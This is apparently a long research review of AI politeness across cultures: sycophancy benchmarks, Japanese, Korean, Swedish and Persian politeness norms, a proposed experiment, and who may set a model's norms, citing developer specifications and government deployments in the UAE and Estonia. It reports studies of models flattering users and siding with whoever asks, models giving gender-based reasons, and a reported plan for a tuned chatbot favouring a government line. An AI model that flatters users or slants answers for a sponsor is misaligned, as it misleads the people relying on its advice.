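Benchmarks of this kind do not reliably distinguish good manners from excessive agreement. *FIGS* (2026) criticises *ELEPHANT*'s scorers for counting every reassuring reply toward sycophancy. The *FIGS* researchers wrote deliberately cold replies that passed *ELEPHANT*, but most of these failed a separate test of whether they acknowledged the user's feelings appropriately. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people judge some sycophantic qualities favourably, such as excitement, but not obsequiousness.

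The problem would be worse across cultures. If a model hinted at a criticism because its user's culture considers hinting polite, it would get a higher sycophancy score, even if the user fully understood the hint. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that indirectness may be polite in some cultures, and that critics consider the theory of face too Western.

The substance of advice matters because affirming advice can affect what people do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. A single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. If prompting a model to follow a culture's norms of politeness also made it more affirming, the prompt could harm the relationships that politeness was meant to protect.

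### Across cultures and languages

*ELEPHANT* also includes a small cross-cultural test based on Rao and colleagues' etiquette scenes. For each of 858 scenes in which someone breaks a local rule, the researchers wrote one message from the rule-breaker and one from a person who took offence. In each message, the writer asked the model to agree that they were being reasonable. Mistral 7B agreed with both sides in 74% of the scenes, GPT-4o in 50%, GPT-5 in 43% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 10%.

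A model that agrees with both people isn't consistently applying the local norm or any other, because its verdict depends on who is asking. A company's assistant could therefore describe a custom correctly and still tell an employee who had just broken it that he had done nothing wrong. However, the test was in English, and it didn't compare replies with and without an instruction to follow local manners.

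Other researchers compare sycophancy across languages. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites earlier work that found different levels of sycophancy in Arabic and English. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) proposes a measure of "language-exclusive sycophancy", in which a model agrees with the user in only one of six languages (Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, English, French and Portuguese) and disagrees or stays neutral in the other five.

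Such a difference could come from ignorance instead of politeness. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, therefore ask each question neutrally first, then again with pressure to accept a false premise. If a model accepts the same false claim in two languages but answered the neutral question correctly in only one, it yielded to the user in that language and may not have known the answer in the other. Pokharel and Agrawal found that equal rates of agreement can come from different mixtures of these failures, and that a model that knows the answer in a language can still yield to pressure.

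Even with that check, changing the language changes too much at once. A model that switches from English to Arabic takes on different forms of address, but it also draws on different texts, with different assumptions about families, bosses and religion. To find out whether the manners affect the advice, researchers need to vary them separately from the language.

### An experiment that would separate them

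The simplest design crosses two choices: whether the prompt names a culture, and whether it states the manners the model should use. The question and the language of the reply stay the same throughout. With Japan as the example, the four prompts might be:

| | No manners stated | Manners stated |
|---|---|---|
| **No culture named** | The question alone | "Address the user by surname and soften your statements." |
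| **Culture named** | "The user is in Japan." | "The user is in Japan. Address the user by surname and soften your statements." |

Researchers would then score the tone of each reply and the action it recommends separately. Let P₀ be the probability that the model recommends confrontation when given the question alone, P_M the probability when the prompt states only the manners, P_C when it names only the culture, and P_CM when it does both. Three differences matter:

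- effect of manners alone = P_M − P₀
- effect of the culture alone = P_C − P₀
- interaction = (P_CM − P_C) − (P_M − P₀)

Suppose the four probabilities, in the order just given, were 34%, 33%, 27% and 26%. The instruction about manners would lower the rate by one percentage point whether or not the prompt named Japan, while naming Japan would lower it by seven. That would support people who want to adapt manners without changing advice, provided the tone scores showed that the model had followed the instruction.

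If P_CM were 20% instead, the interaction would be −6 points. The manners would hardly change the advice on their own, but they would change it considerably when combined with the country's name. A model might behave this way if it took the request for soft statements as a sign that the user held traditional views about confrontation. A company that tested its style rules only without a country's name would miss the problem.

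The manners must be worded as rules for how the model addresses the user, since "avoid direct criticism" could also be read as a rule for the user to follow. They shouldn't mention collectivism or respect for rank, which would bring values into the prompt. The version that doesn't name a culture also shouldn't include Japanese honorifics, which would reveal the country. An extra prompt with an irrelevant style rule, such as "use short paragraphs", would show whether merely adding an instruction changes the advice.

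A judge scoring the replies might mistake gently worded advice to confront someone for advice not to. Readers from the relevant culture could check what each reply advises.

The experiment would need many answers. If a model recommends confrontation about 30% of the time and answers each of 600 questions once under each prompt, a difference of about five points between two prompts could still be chance:

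1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 600) ≈ 0.052

This assumes the answers are independent. Ten answers to each question would reduce the margin to about 1.6 points, small enough to detect an effect the size of the one Won and Hu found for languages.

Existing studies fill parts of the design:

| Study | Question or task alone | Manners only | Culture only | Both | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
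| Won and Hu | Yes | No | Yes, through a persona or a language | No | Tone, guidance and recommended action |
| Tenzer and colleagues | Yes, as a plain translation | No | No | Yes, in two versions | Tone and readers' reactions |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for warmth | No | No | Warmth and factual accuracy |
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes | Partly, through training | No | No | Wording, assumptions and moral verdicts |

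Researchers can't fill the gaps by combining results from different rows, because the studies used different models, questions and measures. Both cultural prompts in Tenzer and colleagues' study also asked for politeness, so neither can show the effect of the culture alone.

Arif and colleagues used all four combinations in their etiquette tests, but their norms described what the user should do, such as avoiding direct criticism. When the advice changed, the model was doing what the prompt asked. Their experiment would become the missing test if it kept the same situations but replaced those norms with rules about how the model should address the user.

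## Disagreement within a culture about its own norms

Writing a rule for how a model should address its users requires deciding what counts as polite in their culture, and people within that culture may disagree. In 1888 the Japanese writer Ozaki Koyo warned that sensible ladies would never end a sentence with *dawa* or *noyo*. By the early twentieth century, as Inoue explains in *gender, language, and modernity*, novelists were giving these endings to respectable female characters, and Japanese people now regard them as typical "women's language". An instruction to write as a well-mannered Japanese woman would have ruled out the endings in 1888 but called for them by the early twentieth century, after a period in which people argued about them.

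### Politeness as a matter of argument

Gino Eelen argued in *A Critique of Politeness Theories* (2001) that linguists had paid too little attention to such arguments. He distinguished people's everyday judgements (politeness1) from the concepts scholars use to explain them (politeness2). According to Hamza, Boz and colleagues, in *Reviews*, Eelen thought that everyday judgements always express approval or disapproval, and that people make them when they have something to gain or lose. People also tend to consider themselves and their own group polite and others rude.

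Suppose a trainee calls a manager by his first name. The manager says this is rude, and the trainee replies that insisting on titles is pompous. Both seem to be describing the office's manners, but they are also disagreeing about how much deference a manager should get. If a researcher interviews only managers and reports that "people here use titles", the report supports the managers' side. A company that copies that sentence into a system prompt then has its assistant follow the managers' norm.

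Eelen also objected to the way politeness theorists use the word "culture". They first use it to label behaviour they have observed, such as many Japanese speakers' hinting, and then to explain that same behaviour. He drew on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu to argue that shared norms grow out of people's dealings with one another. On this view, a norm can change when enough people stop complying. Hamza and colleagues note that Eelen never clearly defines "norm" or "culture" himself and offers no workable method of analysis.

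Richard Watts and Miriam Locher developed similar ideas into what linguists call the discursive approach. They gave up on a universal theory of politeness and studied how people use, and struggle over, words such as "polite" and "rude". Haugh (2007), in *The discursive challenge to politeness research*, accepts that people negotiate politeness as they talk but finds the approach inconsistent. Watts and Locher say they start from ordinary people's understanding, yet they define politeness as behaviour beyond what a situation requires. British, Australian and American speakers whom researchers asked about politeness mentioned being considerate, friendly and respectful, which is often no more than people expect.

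Haugh also recommends that analysts look in the conversation itself for evidence that someone found a remark polite. Occasionally the evidence is a participant's comment on another's manners, but more often it is that one person shows concern and the other returns it. His proposal limits Eelen's argument, because in many conversations people return each other's courtesies without any sign of a dispute. Analysts therefore need to find out case by case whether a norm is contested.

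### Women's language in Japan

Many Japanese scholars have described women's language as an ancient tradition. The linguist Kindaichi Kyosuke wrote in 1942 that it was unique in the world. Inoue disputes this history, partly by comparing two works of fiction. *Ukiyoburo* (1813) is a comic book about customers at a bathhouse, and *Sanshiro* (1909) is a novel about young intellectuals. Both works use the same six sentence endings that combine *da*, a plain form of "is", with a short particle that adds a tone such as emphasis.

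| Ending | Who uses it in 1813 | Who uses it in 1909 |
|---|---|---|
| *da-na*, *da-ne*, *da-yo*, *da-ze*, *da-zo* | Men and women | Men only |
| *da-wa* | Men and women | Women only |

Inoue argues that novelists helped to create the category of women's language. They needed a voice for modern women, including the heroines of the Western novels they were translating, and borrowed one from the schoolgirls they overheard in the street. Intellectuals had condemned that speech as vulgar, but through novels, magazines and advertising it became the speech of respectable women in general. Inoue doesn't claim that real women talked like the characters in *Sanshiro*, and two works of fiction can't show how people spoke.

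Since then, people have disagreed about women's language. In the late 1940s the journalist Suzuki Bunshirō said women should give it up for the sake of equality, and some women in the liberation movement of the 1970s refused to use it. Others think it is dying out and want to preserve it, and pollsters regularly ask the public whether it is becoming corrupted. Inoue's *Vicarious language* draws on fieldwork at a Tokyo company, where female office workers said feminine speech was for middle-aged women. In a separate survey, many women said that among friends they used the feminine endings *wa* and *kashira* only to make fun of people who talk that way.

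The disagreement is also regional. Descriptions of women's language are usually based on standard Japanese, but the novelist Tanabe Seiko praised the Osaka dialect for its gentle and polite women's speech. In *Metapragmatic discourse in self-help books on Japanese women's speech*, Okamoto found that even books teaching women how to speak describe a broader and more complex ideal than scholars do. Okamoto and Shibamoto Smith compared scholarly and media accounts and found that both endorsed the same general picture of feminine speech, but that the media left more room for alternatives.

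Suppose a 25-year-old woman in Tokyo asks a model to write a text message telling a friend she wonders whether it will rain. The model could end the sentence with *kashira*, as a traditional guide might recommend, or with the neutral *kana*. If its only instruction is to follow Japanese norms, the right choice is unclear, because those norms could mean the speech people recommend to women or the speech women her age use.

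Okamoto and Shibamoto-Smith (2016), in *Toward a dynamic model of Japanese language and social meaning*, say that scholars have often confused how people speak with how they are expected to speak. A statement such as "feminine forms are used by women" sounds like an observation but may only repeat a social ideal. A model trained on textbooks and fiction could also reproduce the ideal as if it were actual usage, since writers often give heroines the standard feminine endings.

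### Age and rank in Korean

Korean verb endings mark several levels of speech. "Have you eaten?" is *bap meogeosseo?* in the plain style that close friends use, and adding *-yo* makes it polite. Traditionally, older people could use the plain style with younger people and expect polite endings in return. Even a one-year age difference can matter, which is one reason Koreans often ask each other's age soon after they meet.

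People who defend this custom say that it honours elders, and that an older person's plain speech can be affectionate. Critics object that it lets people talk down to strangers just for looking younger. This criticism dates back to at least 1923, when a leaflet for Korea's Children's Day, associated with the children's writer Bang Jeong-hwan, asked adults to use respectful language with children.

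Employers have raised a different objection, that marking rank in every sentence discourages junior staff from disagreeing. At the technology company Kakao, employees go by English names. In 2017 Samsung Electronics told its staff to replace job titles with a person's name and the respectful suffix *-nim*, though executives and team leaders kept their titles. These policies change forms of address but not verb endings, so an employee can call the chief executive "Brian" and still use honorific verb endings when describing what Brian does.

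A 50-year-old manager at such a company might ask an assistant to draft a note to a new 24-year-old employee. The traditional norm permits the manager to use plain endings, while the company's policy suggests that both use polite ones. An assistant told to follow Korean norms would have to choose between the two. The polite form looks safer because it is unlikely to insult the new employee, but a manager who always uses it with someone he has mentored for years might seem cold.

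### *Du* and *ni* in Swedish

Until the 1960s, Swedes often avoided saying "you" to people they didn't know well. They used the person's title instead, asking a director, for example, *Vill direktören ha kaffe?* ("Would the director like coffee?"). *Du*, the informal "you", was for family, friends and children. *Ni*, the other pronoun, resembles the French *vous* but worked less well as a polite form, because people of higher rank had used it to address those below them who had no title worth mentioning.

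Some reformers hoped that everyone would adopt *ni*. Now I Know's *You Is Now Welcome in Sweden* reports that *ni* often offended the people addressed. It dates the turning point to 1967, when Bror Rexed became head of a national health agency and asked his staff to call him *du*. A contributor to a discussion group, quoted in Language Hat's *du reform*, also credits Olof Palme, who let reporters call him *du* on live broadcasts after he became prime minister in 1969.

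These popular accounts make the change sound quicker and simpler than it was. In Swedish advertising films, forms of address shifted over about fifteen years. Rexed was both following and encouraging a trend, since students and many colleagues of equal rank already called each other *du*.

Swedes continued to disagree about polite address after *du* became the norm. From the 1980s, some young shop assistants began to address customers as *ni*, apparently thinking it courteous. Many older customers disliked it because they remembered *ni* as the word a superior used to an inferior. Both groups want shops to treat customers with respect, but they disagree about what the word means.

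A model writing for a Swedish shop could use *du* for everyone and be right most of the time. But if it had learned that many European languages have a formal pronoun for strangers, it might address older customers as *ni* as a courtesy and offend them. The right choice also depends on which Swedish speakers the instruction covers. Swedish is also an official language of Finland, where speakers have kept *ni* as a polite form more than speakers in Sweden have.

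### Taarof between men and women

The anthropologist William Beeman, in *Language, Status, and Power in Iran* (1986), describes taarof as a contest in which people try to take the lower position, by humbling themselves and raising the other person. Two friends at a door may each insist that the other go first. Iranians disagree about its value. Some see it as generous and considerate, while others, including many younger people, complain that it is tiring and insincere. Iranians often ask one another to stop by saying *taarof nakon* ("don't do taarof"), though saying so can be part of the ritual.

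It is also unclear whether people should use taarof the same way with men and women. Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested whether models did so, using 110 pairs of scenes that differed only in one person's gender and had the same expected reply. All five models did better when the user was a woman, and for two of them the difference was statistically significant.

| Model | Fitting replies to a woman | Fitting replies to a man |
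|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 46.4% | 32.7% |

Some replies were consistent with taarof but gave unrelated reasons. When a female co-worker offered to share her lunch, GPT-4o declined, as an Iranian would at first, but said that sharing food was inappropriate "given our genders". Claude 3.5 Haiku offered to stay behind at a campsite because a woman would be unsafe there alone. The prompts never gave the model's character a gender, but the models often assumed it was a man. Some non-Iranians who took the same test also gave reasons based on gender, writing for example that men should carry heavy bags.

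Gohari Sadr and colleagues say the models may have been partly reflecting real behaviour, since earlier research suggests that Iranians may use more taarof with women. If so, a model told to follow Persian norms could reasonably either apply the same rule to everyone, as the researchers' answer key does, or copy the difference in how Iranians behave. Copying it would be more realistic in one sense, but an Iranian woman who thinks men and women should get the same courtesies could fairly say that the model had sided with those who disagree with her.

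The reason a model gives also matters. Declining the co-worker's lunch to avoid imposing on her would express a very different view of her than declining it because of her gender, though both replies would pass the test.

### What models do with variation

When a prompt names a culture whose members disagree about a norm, a model may default to the best-known version of that culture. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, found some evidence of this in open-ended writing. They first asked models questions with one American and one local answer, such as whether the user's name was more likely to be Sergey or Bill. Models often chose the American answer when the only clue to the user's culture was that the question was in Russian, Turkish, French or Bengali. Adding "I live in Turkey" or the equivalent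 made them choose the local answer much more often, and a single word for a local dish, city or currency had much of the same effect.

The researchers then gave models 24 writing tasks, such as a recipe for a local dish or a story about a boy and his kite, and collected 30 responses to each. They measured how similar the responses were on a scale where unrelated texts score near 0 and identical ones score 1. Naming the country made the responses more alike for all five models. Similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.298 to 0.323 for Llama 3.1 70B. For GPT-4o it rose only from 0.317 to 0.324, which is within the margin of error. When GPT-4o compared pairs of responses, it generally rated those written with the country named as more stereotypical.

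The researchers also tried activation steering on Gemma 2 9B. They derived the direction from prompts with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", and left the country out of the prompt when they steered the model. The table compares the two methods. In the last two columns, a higher score means the judge more often found the writing stereotypical.

| Language of the task | Similarity, language only | Similarity, country named | Similarity, steered | Stereotypes, country named | Stereotypes, steered |
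|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.367 | 0.400 | 0.359 | 0.125 | 0.114 |
| French | 0.341 | 0.374 | 0.352 | 0.192 | 0.267 |
| Russian | 0.265 | 0.312 | 0.283 | 0.158 | 0.089 |
| Turkish | 0.396 | 0.434 | 0.411 | 0.222 | 0.103 |

Steering kept most of the variety that the model showed when given only the language. The evidence on stereotypes is weaker. The stereotype score fell in three of these languages and rose in French, but the margins of error overlap in all four. It fell most clearly on tasks in English, from 0.403 to 0.156. The judge also rated the steered texts as more faithful to the culture in every language except Turkish, but nobody from the cultures checked its ratings.

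Steering had less effect than naming the country in the prompt. On the multiple-choice questions, Gemma chose the Turkish answer 56% of the time when given only the language, 70% to 78% when steered and 92% when the prompt named Turkey. Steering also lowered its score by 2 to 4 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 8 to 11 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. A company that has promised to keep facts the same everywhere would have to take that loss seriously.

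None of these tasks measured politeness, and a model can vary its responses without treating people who disagree fairly. It could write 30 different stories about Turkish families in which every child defers to the father. Still, the results suggest how a bare instruction might affect a disputed norm. If a culture's name draws a model toward familiar images, "Write as a Japanese woman" is likely to produce the feminine endings found in novels and textbooks, regardless of how the user and her friends talk to each other. Veselovsky and colleagues acknowledge that they used each language to represent one culture, so their method can't steer a model toward one side of a dispute among that language's speakers.

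### The people an average leaves out

Researchers who measure a model against a country's average answer can miss the same disagreements. Suppose 100 people in a Korean office rate how acceptable it is for a director to use plain endings to a new employee, from 0 (never) to 10 (always). Sixty of them answer 8 and the other forty answer 2:

average = (60 × 8 + 40 × 2) / 100 = 5.6

A model that answered 5.6 would match the office's average exactly, although nobody there holds that view. It can't use plain endings 56% of the time in a single note, so it has to pick a style. If it follows the majority, forty people get a style they reject. Matching the full spread of answers would represent those forty people's view, but the model still wouldn't know which users hold it.

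Measures of a culture's norms can easily leave out migrants. National surveys sample people who live in a country, so Iranians in Toronto don't count toward Iran's average. The taarof study scored heritage speakers' departures from the expected reply as mistakes, and some may have been. But a family in Toronto can also develop its own habits, and a daughter who asks a model for help with a message to her parents needs it to follow those habits more than Tehran's. Immigrants do appear in their new country's surveys, but usually in numbers too small to affect the result.

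Minorities within a country face a similar problem even when researchers interview many of them, because the majority outweighs them when the answers are combined into a single figure. Okamoto and Shibamoto-Smith describe how some speakers are taken to represent a whole group while others are ignored. Accounts of Japanese treat speakers of the standard language as representative of everyone, so they largely overlook a woman in Osaka who speaks politely in her own dialect.

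People who reject a norm may belong to the majority in every other respect. A Korean director who always uses polite endings with junior staff knows the older custom of using the plain style with them and has rejected it. If an assistant changes his draft to the plain style to make it more Korean, it undoes his deliberate choice.

Politeness can vary a great deal even within a group that looks uniform. Elsweiler and colleagues studied 30 native English speakers from Britain and the United States as they cooked with the help of a chat assistant. Sixteen gave curt commands such as "next" and rarely thanked it. Seven were polite and appreciative, six asked many questions and were occasionally courteous, and one was extremely polite throughout. People may not want an assistant to write the way they write to it, but a company that set one level of politeness for "English speakers" would have had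 at least three common styles to choose from in this small sample. Elsweiler and colleagues warn that AI systems attuned to some politeness norms may serve certain users better than others who speak the same language.

### Norms settled enough to name

People who disagree about one of their culture's rules of politeness usually accept many others. For example, people who argue about whether a director should use plain verb endings to a junior employee may all agree that the employee shouldn't use them to the director. Visitors learn the shared rules because residents follow them fairly consistently.

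In the taarof study, Gohari Sadr and colleagues report that the 11 native speakers agreed with one another 88.48% of the time. They don't explain the calculation, but the figure equals 292 of the 330 answers (11 people times 30 scenes), so it may be the share of answers that matched the group's majority. If so, typically only one or two of the 11 people disagreed with the majority about a scene.

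High agreement is weaker evidence of a shared norm when each answer can only fit the expected pattern or not. If 11 people answered by tossing coins, about 62% of the answers would still match the majority. The heritage speakers and the non-Iranians each reached 76.36%, although the non-Iranians had no taarof norm in common. The native speakers clearly shared something more, but it is more useful to compare their agreement with 62% and 76% than with zero.

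The native speakers also sided with their own majority slightly more often than with the documented norm. Judging by the reported percentages, 279 of their 330 answers matched the researchers' answer key. If 292 matched the majority, then in at least one scene most of the speakers must have gone against the key. The researchers had taken the norms from 15 academic and cultural references and had five native speakers review the scenes, so the mismatch doesn't suggest carelessness. The researchers note that the test records taarof at a particular moment and that customs change.

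Overall agreement can also hide a split. Suppose 98% of older people accept a rule but only 60% of younger people do, and older people make up 80% of the sample. The total is about 90%, so the rule looks settled even though two in five younger people reject it. Before calling a norm settled, researchers should check whether agreement holds within each age group, gender and region, and among people on both sides of any known dispute, which requires more than eleven native speakers.

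The four disputes suggest where the line might fall. The entries in the table are judgements based on these cases and not survey results.

| Language | Probably settled enough to state as a rule | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Use polite endings to an adult stranger | Whether a woman should use feminine endings |
| Korean | Use polite endings to an older stranger | Whether an older person may use plain endings to a younger one |
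| Swedish | *Du* is acceptable to almost anyone | Whether *ni* is courteous to a customer |
| Persian | Insist on paying when a taxi driver offers a free ride | Whether the reply should depend on gender |

The settled rules are narrower than an instruction like "follow the norms of Japan", and people can accept them for different reasons. A Swede who believes in equality and one who just finds titles awkward can both use *du*. The disputed rules mostly concern what people of unequal standing owe each other, so a person's view of them tends to depend on their own standing. A prompt's author can state the settled rules with some confidence. For the disputed rules, naming the country isn't enough, so the author has to specify which version to use or have the model ask the user.

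## Who may choose the norms a model follows

When people disagree about a rule of politeness, whoever writes the cultural instruction has to choose one version or have the model ask. Six parties might claim the right to choose: the developer that trains the model, the company that deploys it, the user, the recipient of a message, a government, and the public through some organised process. Developers' published rules already rank some of these parties.

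### The order of authority

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec itself | No custom can justify helping someone break the law |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in a message it adds | "This user is under 18." |
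| Developer | The company building on the model | "Address customers by surname." |
| User | The person typing | "Call me Min-ji." |
| Guideline | OpenAI's weakest defaults | The tone the model uses when nobody has expressed a preference |
| No authority | Quoted text, search results, the model's own messages | A pasted e-mail in which a client asks for formal address |

OpenAI calls a company's system prompt a "developer message" and keeps the word "system" for its own messages. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 revision did not fundamentally change the order.

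If an airline's assistant received both the third and fourth instructions in the table, it would keep using the customer's surname, because the airline's instruction takes priority over hers. The airline could avoid this by adding "unless they ask otherwise" to its instruction.

OpenAI's Model Spec gives no level of authority to the recipient of a message, the government or the public. A recipient's wishes usually reach the model as quoted text, which it can treat as information but not as an instruction. Governments act through the law or by becoming customers. The public can act only by influencing what OpenAI writes in the Spec.

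*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's final authority on how it wants its Claude models to behave, lists three "principals" whose instructions Claude should weigh: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. In the January 2026 text, Anthropic sets the outer limits, operators adjust Claude's behavior within them, and users adjust it further where the operator allows. An operator can give Claude a persona or restrict it to certain topics, and a user can ask for blunt feedback. But Claude should refuse to demean users in ways they would not want, even if an operator tells it to. A company could therefore require Claude to address users by surname, but not in a way they find degrading.

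### Developers and deploying companies

A developer has the best claim to set limits that nobody else can remove, because it trains the model and is responsible for what the model can do, whoever uses it. It also has to choose some default. But users in other countries never gave it this authority and can't vote its managers out. OpenAI recognises part of this problem, saying that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society. It therefore leaves most choices to companies and users, but it decided for everyone that companies rank above users.

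A company that deploys a model can argue that it should choose the norms because it is responsible for the service. Hotels tell their receptionists how to greet guests, and few people think the guests should set those rules. The company also knows its customers better than the developer does. OpenAI gives companies broad latitude partly because it expects those with overly restrictive rules to lose business in an open market.

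That argument works for an airline whose passengers can fly with someone else. But an employee can't easily replace the writing assistant their employer provides, and a resident renewing a permit can use only one immigration office. Where people can't leave, competition doesn't protect them from manners they find humiliating, so the company or agency needs some other way to hear their objections.

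### A blunt sender and a deferential recipient

Users have a strong claim to choose the norms for messages sent in their name, because they know the relationship and will bear the consequences if a message goes wrong. But politeness is for the benefit of the person addressed, who may understand the words differently.

In an invented case, Anna, a project manager in Rotterdam, asks a model to write to Director Park, whose company in Seoul supplies her with sales figures. She types, "Your figures are wrong. Send correct ones by Thursday." Director Park expects people to use his title and to soften criticism. The model could take any of four approaches.

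| Approach | What the model writes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the sender | "Your figures are wrong. Send correct ones by Thursday." | Park thinks Anna holds him in contempt |
| Follow the recipient completely | "Director Park, thank you for your team's hard work. We would be grateful if you could look at the figures again when convenient." | Park doesn't learn that the figures are wrong or that there is a deadline |
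| Keep the content and change the address | "Director Park, thank you for sending the figures. They contain errors. Could you please send corrected ones by Thursday?" | Anna wanted to sound angry |
| Ask the sender | "Director Park may expect more formal wording. Shall I add his title and phrase this as a request?" | Anna has to stop and answer |

The best argument for following Park's norms is that he is the reader. If Anna means only to report an error and he takes her words as an insult, the blunt version misrepresents her. Buss would advise Anna to depart from her own code of manners for the same reason. Park's expectations are therefore good evidence of what the words will convey to him.

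They don't give him authority over what Anna says. He may expect a supplier's customer to hide a mistake to protect his face, or expect humbler language from women than from men. Anna can owe him respect without owing him either. The model may also be wrong about Park, who might work for one of the Korean companies that have dropped titles.

The third draft usually suits both of them, but it isn't neutral. If Park has sent wrong figures three months in a row, Anna may have chosen to be curt so that he would notice. For a similar case, a passage in the 2026 Spec, quoted by Mowshowitz, allows a model to point out that a user might later regret sending an angry e-mail, but leaves the decision to the user, even if the model expects the user to change their mind. On that principle, the model can offer Anna the third draft but shouldn't send it in place of hers without telling her.

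In the January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to give a recipient some consideration without treating him as a principal. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side but not represent its interests. By this standard, Claude could suggest more respectful wording for Anna's e-mail but could not drop the deadline for Park's comfort.

Asking respects Anna's authority, but an assistant that asked about every e-mail would be tiresome. A simple rule is to ask when

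p × L > c

where p is the chance that the model's preferred draft is the wrong one, L is the cost of sending it, and c is the cost of the question, all judged roughly. Say that a question takes Anna one minute. For a routine order, a 5% chance of a mistake that takes ten minutes to repair gives an expected cost of half a minute, so the model shouldn't ask. For a complaint to an important supplier, a 20% chance of a two-hour repair gives 24 minutes, so it should.

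The formula doesn't specify whose losses L includes. If L covers only Anna's time, Park's humiliation counts only when it leads to a loss for her. If L also includes the losses to Park, the recipient, they affect when the model asks, but Anna still decides what it sends.

Asking becomes harder when an agent sends dozens of messages without showing them to anyone. Anna would then need to state a standing preference, such as "Use titles with clients, but never soften a deadline." Park may also have an assistant that rewords his incoming mail. If Anna's assistant changes "by Thursday" to "by Thursday if possible", and Park's changes that to "at your convenience", the deadline is lost even though both assistants were polite. A fixed rule against altering dates, amounts and statements of fault would prevent this, whichever norms the assistants followed.

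### The Emirati project

Governments can claim an authority that companies lack, because they make laws for everyone in a territory, run schools, and decide which languages public offices use. But a government also has an interest in how people talk about it, and may present deference to its leaders as a national norm of politeness.

The most prominent case involves the United Arab Emirates. In *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, Albergotti (2026) reported for the news site Semafor that OpenAI was working with the Emirati company G42 on a version of ChatGPT tuned for the country. People familiar with the project said this version would accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

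OpenAI officials confirmed to Semafor that the tuned version was for the UAE's government. The global version would remain available in the country and would notify users when local law restricted an answer. On the same day, OpenAI published its policy that localization may change ChatGPT's tone but not the substance of its answers. The claim about a political line comes from one unnamed source, and the details were still under discussion when the report appeared.

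Albergotti notes that the chairman of G42, an OpenAI customer, is the UAE president's brother and the government's national security adviser, and that MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025. OpenAI therefore has financial reasons to accommodate the UAE, whatever it thinks about the right way to adapt a model.

OpenAI and Abu Dhabi have since expanded their relationship, signing a series of agreements on 2 November after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the crown prince of Abu Dhabi (The National, 2026, *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education*). Gnana (2026), in *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI*, reported a deal with the state energy company on the same day. A senior official told Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, that the partnership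 had begun early in the year. Abu Dhabi expects the partnership to cut processing times from days to minutes, and plans to make AI agents part of the government workforce.

These agreements make the choice of norms matter more, because residents can use another chatbot for conversation but depend on their government to process their applications. The agreements don't establish whether OpenAI has finished the tuned version or how it handles politics.

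OpenAI's rules may also protect those residents less than its public promises suggest. The localization clause doesn't bind organisations that run their own ChatGPT subscriptions from OpenAI, and a ministry with its own edition could be one of them. Other red lines apply to every deployment, which OpenAI says includes its projects with governments. They forbid using the models for manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". OpenAI would have to judge whether a model that consistently praised the monarchy violated either prohibition.

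### The Estonian schools

In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a project with the Estonian government to give secondary school students and teachers a version of ChatGPT made for education. OpenAI now describes the project as a national, research-driven programme led by the education ministry through the AI Leap Foundation. The state pays half the cost and private companies the other half, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*.

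According to Apolitical, a platform for public servants, the pilot year covered all 154 upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers. Estonian schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in formal teaching until the law changed in December 2025, so students had to wait until late January 2026, several months longer than their teachers. The Innovator reports that Estonian scientists helped OpenAI's scientists develop the product.

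Estonia asked for a change of manner too. Eesti Elu, an Estonian-Canadian newspaper, describes the students' versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as "Socratic", because they guide students to a solution with questions. If a student asks for the derivative of x² sin x, an ordinary chatbot would answer 2x sin x + x² cos x, while a Socratic one might ask which rule applies to a product of two functions.

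The Socratic reply also changes the substance, since it withholds the answer. But teachers do this too, and a student can understand why the chatbot does it and check the answer elsewhere. The reply doesn't leave the student with a false belief about calculus, whereas a history tutor tuned to present one party's view of the past could mislead students even if it asked questions in the same patient style.

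Estonia's government also has power over the tool's users, since students are minors who didn't choose it and the ministry decides what school is for. The two countries differ mainly in what each government reportedly wanted and how people can respond. Estonian voters can remove a government whose school policy they dislike, while Emiratis can't vote out their rulers. A request for a favourable political line also protects the people who make it, unlike a request for patient teaching.

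### Four requests in one

A government rarely separates its requests about language, etiquette, law and politics. Suppose an official asks OpenAI for "an assistant that speaks like one of us and respects our country", and a resident then asks the assistant what people dislike about a new rent rule. The instructions in this table are invented.

| Part of the request | Instruction | What happens to the reply |
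|---|---|---|
| Language | "Answer in Emirati Arabic." | The resident gets the same criticisms in the local dialect |
| Etiquette | "Give officials their full titles." | The minister's title appears beside the criticisms |
| Law | "Omit statements that a court has banned." | One criticism disappears, and a notice says what type of material is missing |
| Politics | "Present government policy favourably." | Lawful criticisms disappear or shrink to a line at the end |

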